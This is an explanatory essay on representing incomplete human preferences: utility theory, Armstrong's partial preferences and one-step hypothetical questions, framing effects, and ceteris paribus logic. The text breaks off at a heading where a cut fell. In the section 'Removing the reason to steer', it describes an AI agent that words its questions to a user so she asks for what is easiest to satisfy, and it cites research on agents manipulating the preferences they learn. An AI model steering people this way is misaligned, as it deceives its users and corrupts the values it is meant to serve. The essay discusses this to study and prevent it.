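# Representing preferences without a complete utility function

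## What a utility function requires and what people have instead

A person prefers one thing to another when they judge it more desirable or more worth choosing. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and values, usually represents preferences by a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. In the most demanding version, the outcomes are whole worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things are, including their history. A utility function is useful in practice because, once the numbers exist, the agent can choose by finding the highest one.

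People do not assign utility numbers to situations. They can rank some situations but not others, and they usually do so by comparing a few features and assuming everything else stays the same. Researchers who study incomplete preferences ask how much can be inferred from these limited comparisons, and what to do where a comparison is missing.

Ana, for example, is looking for a flat. She compares flats by commute (short or long), storage (a bicycle room or a car space), and noise (quiet or noisy). She doesn't consider anything else about the flats or the world. Three features with two values each make eight kinds of flat, which form 28 pairs.

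### Preference relations

Decision theorists start from a single relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that Ana considers A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them if both hold. If neither holds, the pair is unranked, which differs from indifference because an indifferent person has compared the two and found them equally good.

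For numbers to represent Ana's preferences exactly, the relation has to meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives as follows.

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: for any A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A preorder is a transitive relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. It can leave some pairs of options unranked unless it is also complete.

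The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she came with and thirty cents less. The argument works only if she keeps paying at every step regardless of what happened before, and a real collector might well notice and stop.

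There are also apparent counterexamples, which matter for people who compare a few features at a time. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks. The three judgements need not be consistent, as the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued. John Broome replies that a fully described option should not become better or worse because of what it is compared with. He may be right about fully described options, but people rarely have full descriptions in mind, so their small comparisons can produce loops as well as gaps.

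### From rankings to numbers

For a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the ranking exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and this order is transitive, so any ranking that numbers represent must also be complete and transitive. Conversely, given a complete and transitive ranking, let the utility of each option be the number of options that it is at least as good as. Transitivity ensures that a strictly preferred option gets a higher count and that tied options get the same count. If A's count is at least as high as B's, then A cannot rank below B, and because the ranking is complete, A must be at least as good as B.

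Without completeness, the counts still work in one direction, since A has the higher number whenever A ≻ B. But the numbers also order pairs of flats that Ana never ranked, and anyone who sees a 5 and a 7 beside such a pair will assume she prefers the flat with the 7. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory of utility that does not assume every pair of alternatives is comparable. Under fairly wide conditions, the set of all one-directional functions determines the preferences, though a single function may not.

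A utility function of this sort is ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of the options, not the distances between them. Averaging its values is therefore not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of two fifty-fifty gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if 5 is the top outcome, relabeling it as 10 preserves the order and gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

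A cardinal utility function also records the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that lotteries can measure these gaps. Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can offer them Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the person's answers determine the rest of the scale.

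This procedure assumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on preferences among lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

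Both new conditions have critics. Continuity conflicts with many people's feeling that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, although the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note. The standard case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires people to rank the options the same way in both choices.

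Ana's trouble starts earlier, with completeness, which now covers lotteries as well as flats. She must be able to rank a 41% chance of one flat against a 43% chance of another. If she cannot, the theorem does not apply to her and cannot be used to supply the missing comparison.

### Why nobody can list a complete ranking

Suppose a person cares about 30 yes-or-no features of how their life goes. These features can combine in 2^30 ways, giving about 1.07 billion outcomes and 5.8 × 10^17 pairs of outcomes. Comparing every pair, at one comparison a second, would take about 18 billion years.

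If the ranking is transitive, a person can sort the outcomes as a computer sorts a file, without comparing every pair. This takes about 31 billion comparisons, or close to a thousand years. Someone who met all the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and knew their best and worst outcomes, could match each remaining outcome to a lottery between those two. This takes a little over a billion questions, or 34 years, but each answer must be an exact probability. Both methods still require completeness, because the person must be able to answer every question they meet. Thirty features is also not many, and each additional feature doubles the number of outcomes.

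A person might rank any two outcomes by a rule instead of a stored list, just as anyone can say which of two whole numbers is larger without having memorised the pairs. The simplest such rule gives each feature a fixed score and adds up the scores, so 30 numbers replace a billion. This rule fails when the features interact. For example, whether Ana wants a bicycle room or a car space may well depend on how far she has to travel.

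Most decisions do not require a full ranking. If a person is choosing one of five objects and knows that she likes A best, she has no reason to rank the other four.

### Comparing a few features at a time

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then working on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, came to this question because he wanted to define what an AI should learn about a person's preferences. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he traces the project to his earlier result that it is mathematically impossible to work out both what a person wants and how rational they are from their behaviour alone. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and the moves fit either account. Some further assumption about where preferences are is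 therefore needed, and Armstrong assumes they lie in people's mental models, in the moments when someone pictures two possibilities and judges one better.

These models are small. *Partial preferences and models* (Armstrong, 2019) describes someone deciding whether to walk or run home. They may consider foreground features, such as how tired they are, how they will look to passers-by, or whether they will be in time to meet a friend. Sweden's GDP, the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 probe and the number of deaths from malaria are background features, and the person can be badly wrong about all of them without this changing their decision. Background features are irrelevant only within a normal range, however, since the person would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on their head.

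Armstrong calls a judgement made inside such a model a partial preference. Ana's preference for a quiet flat is an example. Noise is in the foreground, and the housing market, her job and her health are in the background, where she assumes they will stay roughly as they are.

Armstrong wanted to build a utility function out of these pieces because he thought anything else would drift. For example, someone with circular tastes in dessert might trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, then notice the circle and stop. The dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. This is a reason to want a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that people already have one.

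### Two kinds of gap

When a comparison is missing, the person may have a ranking they have not stated, or they may have no ranking. Suppose nobody has asked Ana whether she would mind a noisy flat. If asked, she would say yes at once, and she would have said the same yesterday, however the question was worded, so she already has a ranking. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. More information about pandas may not help, because the person has no common basis for comparing the two losses.

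A person who has no ranking of some options may still be able to form one, in more than one way. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong gives the example of an elected leader who begins to act like an autocrat. Citizens believe they should resist tyranny but put up with a bad government until the next election, and this case resembles both. Which view people apply can depend on the order in which they hear the facts, and Armstrong concludes that "people don't actually have preferences here".

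The two kinds of gap call for different treatment. A completion is a complete ranking that agrees with every comparison already made. Most decision theorists require only that incomplete preferences have at least one completion that satisfies the other rules of rationality, especially transitivity. If Ana has a ranking she has not stated, one completion is correct and the others misdescribe her. If she has none, several completions may describe her equally well, and picking one attributes preferences to her that she does not have.

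How common each kind of gap is remains in dispute. The economist Amartya Sen has stressed gaps that close with information. A medical treatment and a trip abroad are very different goods, for example, but someone who knows the state of her own health may have little trouble choosing between them. Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, reply that many gaps come from conflicting points of view that a person cannot merge into one judgement, not from missing facts. They describe someone who prefers one Boston flat to another but has no preference between either of them and a flat in New York. If both Boston flats tied with the New York one, they would also have to tie with each other, so at least one of the comparisons is a gap. The example does not settle which kind of gap it is, because a person who had not thought hard enough might answer in the same way.

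People's choices do not show that their preferences are complete either. Some economists define preference as choice, which makes preferences complete by definition, since a person who must choose will choose something. But Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have made up their minds. If only two flats are left and the agent wants an answer by five o'clock, Ana will name one, but her choice is weak evidence that she had ranked them.

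Suppose Ana has said that, other things equal, she prefers a short commute to a long one and a quiet flat to a noisy one. Each statement orders four of the 28 pairs. Transitivity orders two more, because she must prefer a quiet flat with a short commute to a noisy one with a long commute and the same storage. Of the remaining 18 pairs, sixteen compare a flat with a bicycle room to one with a car space. She has said nothing about storage, though she might well have an answer if asked. The other two pairs compare a quiet flat with a long commute to a noisy flat with a short one. Ana may know which she would rather have, or she may have no way of weighing sleep against travelling time. What she has said so far is consistent with either possibility.

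## Obtaining comparisons from a person

To learn whether Ana prefers a quiet flat with a long commute or a noisy flat with a short one, we could wait to see which she rents. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". The inference works if Ana reliably picks what she likes best, but people make mistakes. If she rents the noisy flat, she may care more about a short commute than about sleep, or she may have viewed the flat on a Sunday and forgotten about weekday traffic.

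### Why watching is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the impossibility result that led Armstrong to his project. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p, which contains all the person's skill and biases, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule giving the person's action in every situation. Someone who watches for long enough learns the person's policy, π, and a planner and reward function explain it if p(R) = π. Different pairs can explain the same policy, so more observation does not remove the ambiguity about what the person wants.

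Any reward function can be half of such an explanation, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and outputs π anyway. Three simple explanations fit every policy:

- A rational agent. The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- An anti-rational agent. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
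- An agent with no preferences. The reward is always 0, and the planner outputs the person's policy regardless.

Suppose Ana rents the noisy flat. She may be rational and have wanted it. She may be anti-rational, meaning that she wanted to avoid it but always chooses what she wants least. Or she may have no preferences and only a habit of renting flats like that one. She would act the same way in all three cases, even in situations nobody has observed yet, so we cannot tell which is true by watching her further.

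*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two theories in physics with identical predictions, where the choice might not matter because either will do for making predictions. But anyone who wants to help Ana has to act on her reward function, and acting on −R instead of R would mean finding her the flat she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever a helper does, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which the helper's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

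When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. We can turn a program for any pair that fits the data into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations above takes only a few more lines than the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

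Simplicity also fails to distinguish the true reward function from its negative. We can take the true planner and reward function, negate the reward, and have the planner reverse the sign of whatever reward it receives. The two sign changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is much more complex than the three simple ones. For example, a realistic planner would have to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. The two minus signs are enough to make the case against simplicity even if this claim is wrong.

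People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and which ways of pursuing it are sensible. They call these normative assumptions, and they cannot be learned from observation alone.

One could assume that a person's reasoning reveals their preferences. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, because his confidence convinces her that he has the tens. These opposite aims lead to the same call, but someone who could see her reasoning could tell them apart. If she wants money, she works out her chance of winning from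 the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer would still need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Armstrong's decision to look for preferences in people's mental models is an assumption of this kind, and he presents it as a choice that the facts do not force. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the post in which he explains how to collect such judgements, doubted that anything in the mind is a preference. On this view, the word only describes a pattern in what people do. That may be right, but relying on patterns of action brings back the problem of the three Anas.

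### Asking short questions

At any moment a person is thinking about very few of their preferences. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about their taste in music, although they could answer a question about it at once. Armstrong proposes to draw out such preferences with one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions meant not to lead the person far from their present state of mind. An email or something on television could also work, since the person only has to imagine a situation and judge it. The judgement has a direction and a strength, or weight, which matters when preferences conflict.

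*One-step hypothetical preferences* requires each question to be the first that the person meets in some short period, such as a week. This is because every question changes people a little, and a long series could lead them almost anywhere. The subject can still be new to them, as in Armstrong's example of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them suddenly turned up. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer, he replied "a bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict each other sometimes, but not to be random.

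Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin, at many times of day and in many wordings, each time as if for the first time. The answers would vary, with an average of about 5.5 in his illustration. They would depend partly on the time of day and on whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. The word "handmade" might appeal to a strong liking for handmade things, or it might only give the person a moment's pleasure. Keeping only the average would lose this information, so it is better to record the spread as well, along with the wording and time of each answer.

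Armstrong thinks one or two questions about the violin will change the person's attitude to it, which spoils the later answers. A commenter replied that the early answers might be the worse ones, since opinions usually improve with thought. A second answer is better if the person has remembered something relevant, but worse if they are trying to be consistent with the first. As a partial remedy, Armstrong suggests using the person's answers about other things. If Ana prices most objects higher in the evening, the elicitor can adjust a single evening answer about the violin to account for this.

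Spreading questions over several weeks also helps when a person's tastes vary. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples then too. If asked today what they will want tomorrow, this person will answer incorrectly however the question is worded.

### Simple and composite answers

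Some questions lead a person to reason through several considerations before answering. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral threatened a relic that some people believe to be part of the True Cross. Armstrong considered whether ten firefighters should go in to save it if there were a 10% chance that all ten would die. He did not believe in the relic's origin, but he valued it as a medieval object and gave some weight to the millions of people who would appreciate it. He noticed that he didn't particularly miss historical objects lost in the past. He treated a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death. The firefighters had accepted such risks as part of their job, but they were probably young and had many years to lose. He decided that the relic was not worth the risk, but said that a lower risk or a more treasured object would change his mind.

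This answer is a composite partial preference. It contains several simple partial preferences, and the reasoning that connects them reflects a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count. Someone who immediately says that no object is worth a human life expresses a simple partial preference, because they have made one comparison in one mental model. The opposite reply, that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten lives, is also simple.

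When a person's answer combines several preferences, the elicitor should record those preferences and how the person combined them, instead of treating the verdict as another preference. The verdict depends on the details of the case. If the chance of death fell from 10% to 0.1%, Armstrong might well send the firefighters in without having changed any of his values. Recording the verdict as a separate preference would also count the same considerations twice.

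### How the question chooses the foreground

The way a question presents the options also affects which features a person compares. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, which Hsee calls joint evaluation. The others saw and priced only one, which he calls separate evaluation.

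Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one, which had a torn cover, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller one, which looked new. Hsee suggests that most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot, though anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, so the number of entries was useful only when they had another number to compare it with.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many similar results. In one of Hsee's experiments, 112 students set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written more programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and the other had better grades on a five-point scale. In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. The table gives the average offers. The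 dictionary offers come from Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on rationality.

| Options | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: 20,000 entries and torn / 10,000 entries and like new | $27 / $19 | $20 / $24 |
| Programmer: 70 programs and grade 3.0 / 10 programs and grade 4.9 | $33,200 / $31,200 | $26,800 / $32,700 |
| CD player, no range given: 0.003% distortion and 5 discs / 0.01% distortion and 20 discs | $228 / $204 | $212 / $256 |
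| Same CD players, range given | $222 / $186 | $222 / $177 |

The CD player experiment is the best test of the explanation. Hsee told some of the students that distortion ranged from 0.002% in the best players to 0.012% in the worst. This let them judge a single player's sound, and the reversal disappeared.

In the dictionary study, the change between joint and separate evaluation was far larger than chance would explain, but the difference between $20 and $24 could be due to chance. If students who saw only one dictionary had no real preference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

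Later work supports the general effect. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) describes a mostly successful replication of three of the 1998 studies. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk on the same project, reports separate-evaluation effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations with 403 participants, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. The replication found weaker support for the unsurprising finding that people who see both options prefer the one with more.

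Not every effect of wording replicates. Earlier research had found that people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose one option or reject one. *Accentuation and compatibility* reports a close replication with 1,026 people and eight problems. Two problems gave effects similar to the original, two gave opposite effects and four gave none. An elicitor should therefore test different wordings rather than assume that a particular change will matter.

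Seeing options together gives people more information, but it can also mislead them. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) points out that people often choose between options side by side and then experience only one of them. Ana may see two flats in an afternoon and be struck by a difference she would never notice while living in either. *When two wrongs make a right* describes a case in which separate evaluation does better. Improving a car from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 500 gallons over 10,000 miles, while improving it from 20 to 40 saves only 250, but people tend to assume that savings rise in proportion to efficiency. People who judge one upgrade at a time respond less and less to larger figures, which happens to bring their answers closer to the truth.

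Asking people how much they would pay for something may reduce the influence of context. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay*, suggest that questions about money make people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. That makes the answers steadier, but they could reflect the market more than the person's own liking.

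### The focusing illusion

The same problem affects how people imagine their lives. Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California for *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to 5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

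Californians were much happier with their climate than Midwesterners, by 2.35 points, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives overall, with a gap of 0.01 points after adjustment for differences between the student bodies. Yet both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied overall, Midwesterners by 0.57 points and Californians by 0.64. Students also rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale).

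People who judge a whole while attending to part of it give that part too much weight, which Schkade and Kahneman call a focusing illusion. A student who imagines moving from Ohio to California thinks about the weather because it would change, while a student who already lives in California mostly thinks about other things. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, Schkade and Kahneman say that it is difficult or impossible to give the right weights to what is in focus and what is in the background at the same time, and anyone answering a one-step hypothetical faces this problem.

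The study compared different people and did not follow anyone who moved, so it doesn't show that a particular student would be no happier after moving to California. No direct replication seems to have been published, but Schkade and Kahneman cite an earlier study in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. But a prompt does not always change people's answers. Half of the students in the California study learned at the start that it was about climate, and they rated climate no more important than the others did.

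### Removing the reason to steer

Since wording can change an answer, a questioner with a stake in the answer can bias it. Suppose one program both questions Ana and searches for her flat, and its score depends on how well the flat matches what she said. If most of the available flats have car spaces, the program scores higher when she asks for a car space, so it has an incentive to word its questions to get that answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general conflict, in which an agent that learns its future values while following its current ones has an incentive to manipulate what it learns.

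Being unsure what a person wants does not remove an agent's motive to manipulate them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that is almost certain of a person's reward function, but assigns a small probability to whatever the person wants after manipulation also being a true preference. If the agent creates a new preference that is very easy to satisfy, and satisfying it does little harm by the original reward function, even that small probability can make manipulation worthwhile.

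Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Designers can make an agent indifferent by compensating it. Suppose the program's expected score is 0.9 if Ana asks for a car space and 0.5 if she asks for a bicycle room. If the designers add 0.4 to the score whenever she asks for a bicycle room, the expected score is 0.9 either way, and the program gains nothing by influencing her. It also gains nothing by asking good questions, so the designers need some other way to make it accurate. If a person asks the questions, it may be enough for someone with no stake in the result to write them in advance.

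### Two questions for Ana

To fill the gap in Ana's ranking, the elicitor describes two flats that both have a bicycle room and asks her to imagine leaving work at half past six. One is fifteen minutes from work on a noisy street, and the other is fifty minutes away on a quiet one. Ana pictures a crowded train, picks the noisy flat, and says she would pay up to $60 a month more for it.

Three weeks later the elicitor describes the same two flats, but asks Ana to imagine lying in bed at two in the morning. This time she pictures lorries going past. She picks the quiet flat and would pay up to $90 a month more for it.

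The elicitor should first check that she pictured the same flats both times. At half past six she may have assumed that the traffic stops at night. If so, her answers do not conflict, because they were about different situations. The elicitor can correct the assumption and ask again later.

The elicitor should next check whether she had enough information to judge each feature, as with the CD players. The elicitor could tell her that commutes from the flats she can afford range from ten to seventy minutes, and that the noise would probably wake her four nights a month. If she now gives the same answer to both questions, the elicitor can record that ranking and the information she based it on.

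If the answers still differ, the elicitor can ask Ana to think through an ordinary week in one flat and then, on another day, a week in the other. This is closer to how she will live, and it brings both the train and the lorries to mind. Her answer will probably be composite, so the elicitor should record its parts. The elicitor can also ask which of the original scenes she thinks should count for more, but that answer may be no more stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

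If none of this settles the matter, the elicitor should leave the pair unranked and keep both answers, with their wordings and weights. Averaging the answers would give a mild but definite preference for the quiet flat, worth $15 a month, which Ana never expressed. She gave two strong answers in opposite directions, $150 apart. If the elicitor kept asking until her answers agreed, the repeated questioning might have caused the agreement.

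## Separating foreground from background and writing the comparison down

When Ana says that a quiet flat is better than a noisy one, she compares one feature and leaves out everything else. To use her answer later, the elicitor needs to know which pairs of flats it applies to. She probably means that if two flats differ only in noise, the quiet one is better. She can't mean that every quiet flat is better than every noisy one, because she hasn't decided between a quiet flat with a long commute and a noisy flat with a short one. Writing her preference down exactly takes care, because real flats never differ in only one way and "everything else" includes the rest of the world.

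### Armstrong's first definition

In March 2019 Armstrong described a world by the values of N variables. A partial model of such worlds has three parts:

- a set Y of possible foregrounds, which contain the features the person is thinking about
- a set Z of possible backgrounds, which contain everything else
- a map, written as a plus sign, that combines any foreground y and background z into a world, y + z.

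A partial preference consists of two foregrounds, y₊ and y₋, and the judgement that y₊ + z is a better world than y₋ + z for every background z in Z. Here y + z is the world with foreground y and background z, not an ordinary sum. Armstrong requires only that small changes to y and z can move the world in any direction, so that foreground and background together cover every variable.

For Ana, y₊ is "quiet", y₋ is "noisy", and z contains the commute, the storage and the rest of the world. If we consider only the features of the flats, there are four backgrounds (two commutes times two kinds of storage), so her preference ranks the flats within each of four pairs. It doesn't compare a quiet flat with a noisy one that has a different background.

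Z contains only backgrounds in which the other variables lie in a reasonable range. If it contained every conceivable background, almost no preference would hold for every z. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home can normally ignore Sweden's GDP, but not if it has suddenly fallen to zero. Ana would not prefer the quiet flat if the street were quiet because a gas leak had emptied it.

Nobody writes this range down, and Ana could not list all the events that would change her mind. Armstrong says that people's sense of the background is implicit, incomplete and often wrong, but that this usually doesn't matter. By definition, both worlds in a comparison have the same background, and the person prefers the same foreground on every background in the range, so they don't need to know which background is the real one.

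A mistake about the range itself is more serious. Suppose Ana starts working at night and sleeping during the day. A street that is silent at night but has a school on it may now be the worse choice. If she still thinks of it as "the quiet one", she is using her comparison outside the range in which she made it.

### Other things being equal

Armstrong suspected that others had already developed this idea, and asked his readers what to search for. Philosophers call it *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant better than a square table that is otherwise much the same, for example in height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

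The logicians Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) began the formal study of such statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), von Wright based his logic on five principles. Two of these are that nobody prefers p to q and also q to p, and that preferences are transitive. Another splits preferences containing "or", so that someone who would rather fly than take a bus or a train would rather fly than take a bus, and would rather fly than take a train.

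The remaining two principles concern what a person is comparing. A person can have both a raincoat and an umbrella, so "I prefer a raincoat to an umbrella" could mean several things. Von Wright takes it to mean that a raincoat without an umbrella is better than an umbrella without a raincoat. He also requires the preference to hold whatever else is true, as long as it is true on both sides, which he calls amplification. Someone prefers p to q exactly when they prefer "p and r" to "q and r", and also "p and not r" to "q and not r", for every r that doesn't appear in the statement.

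*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) illustrates amplification with boots. Someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella must prefer it both with and without boots. They may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, because those two options also differ in the boots. Amplification is Armstrong's "for every z" without the restriction to a reasonable range.

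The meaning of "all else equal" also depends on which features we use to describe the options. Suppose we describe flats by noise, storage and a feature called "fit", which a flat has if it is either quiet with a short commute or noisy with a long one. These features identify each of the eight flats just as well as the original three. But if a noisy flat becomes quiet while fit stays the same, the commute has to change. "Quiet is better, all else equal" now ranks a quiet flat with a long commute above a noisy flat with a short one, a comparison Ana has not made.

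Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, criticise von Wright for overlooking the difficulties of tying "all else" to the wording. They start with a simpler reading, in which every outcome of one kind is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and show that it fails as soon as a person has two preferences. Suppose a person prefers well-paid jobs to badly paid ones, and short hours to long ones. On the simple reading, the first preference makes a well-paid job with long hours at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the second implies the reverse. The two jobs must then be equally good, so the person can't consistently prefer one to the other.

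Doyle and Wellman solve this by grouping outcomes that count as the same apart from the features being compared. Preferring p to q then means that any outcome with p but not q is at least as good as any outcome in the same group with q but not p. For a strict preference, the reverse must not also hold. Ana's preference about noise has four groups, each containing one quiet flat and one noisy flat. The groups can differ between comparisons, but somebody has to specify them, so they are no longer an accidental result of the vocabulary.

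Doyle and Wellman also let a preference apply only within a set of possible outcomes, much as Armstrong's applies only within a range. If p is at least as good as q throughout one set, it is at least as good throughout any smaller set. But they also prove that whenever such a comparison fails, the opposite preference holds strictly within some set of outcomes. We can find such a set by keeping a single pair of outcomes for which the comparison fails and discarding the rest. For example, if we kept only flats on streets that a gas leak had emptied, Ana would prefer noisy flats to quiet ones. A vague range is therefore harmless only while everyone who uses the comparison stays well inside it.

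The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians usually derive preferences of this kind from rankings of whole possible worlds, although nobody can think about anything so large. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson instead uses smaller alternatives that are complete only for the matter at hand, meaning that each one settles every question that any of the others settles. The eight flats are such a set, because each has a definite commute, storage and noise level and leaves everything else open. Hansson then uses a function to select which pairs of alternatives are relevant to a comparison. It can select pairs by similarity, which fits the table example, since a round table and a square one can hardly have identical tops and legs. However, someone then has to judge which differences are significant.

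Hansson also corrects a flaw in von Wright's treatment of compatible options. Suppose Ana says she prefers a quiet flat with a short commute to a quiet flat. On von Wright's reading, the better option would have to be both quiet and not quiet. Hansson drops the "and not" part from an option that already implies the other. Ana is then comparing a quiet flat with a short commute to a quiet flat without one, which is presumably what she meant.

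### All else equal and all else normal

People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean "in normal circumstances". Van Benthem and colleagues separate the two meanings with the example of someone who prefers red wine to white unless they are eating fish. If "ceteris paribus" means "all else normal", and eating fish is not normal, this person prefers red wine ceteris paribus, because the preference is only about meals without fish. If it means "all else equal", we compare the two wines with the same food, and the person has to prefer red with every food. They prefer white with fish, so they do not prefer red wine ceteris paribus.

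The "equal" and "normal" readings each exclude cases that the other allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. Under the "equal" reading, this is not an exception to his preference, because the wines differ in more than colour. But unless the background is limited, that reading also requires him to prefer poisoned red wine to poisoned white. The "normal" reading excludes poison, but on its own it lets us compare a cheap red wine with an excellent white one, as long as both are normal.

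Armstrong's definition requires all else to be both equal and normal. All else is equal because the background is the same on both sides of the comparison, and normal because that background belongs to Z. Ana's preference for quiet flats then applies to pairs of flats that match in every other way, in a world that is roughly as she expects.

Neither part is easy to write out in full. Van Benthem and colleagues show that a logic of preference can express "in normal circumstances" if someone supplies a finite list of the normal conditions. In practice the list may be infinite or unknown, and it has to come from outside the logic. They also give a complete set of rules for reasoning about "all else equal" when the list of things to hold equal is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open for infinite lists.

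### More than two values

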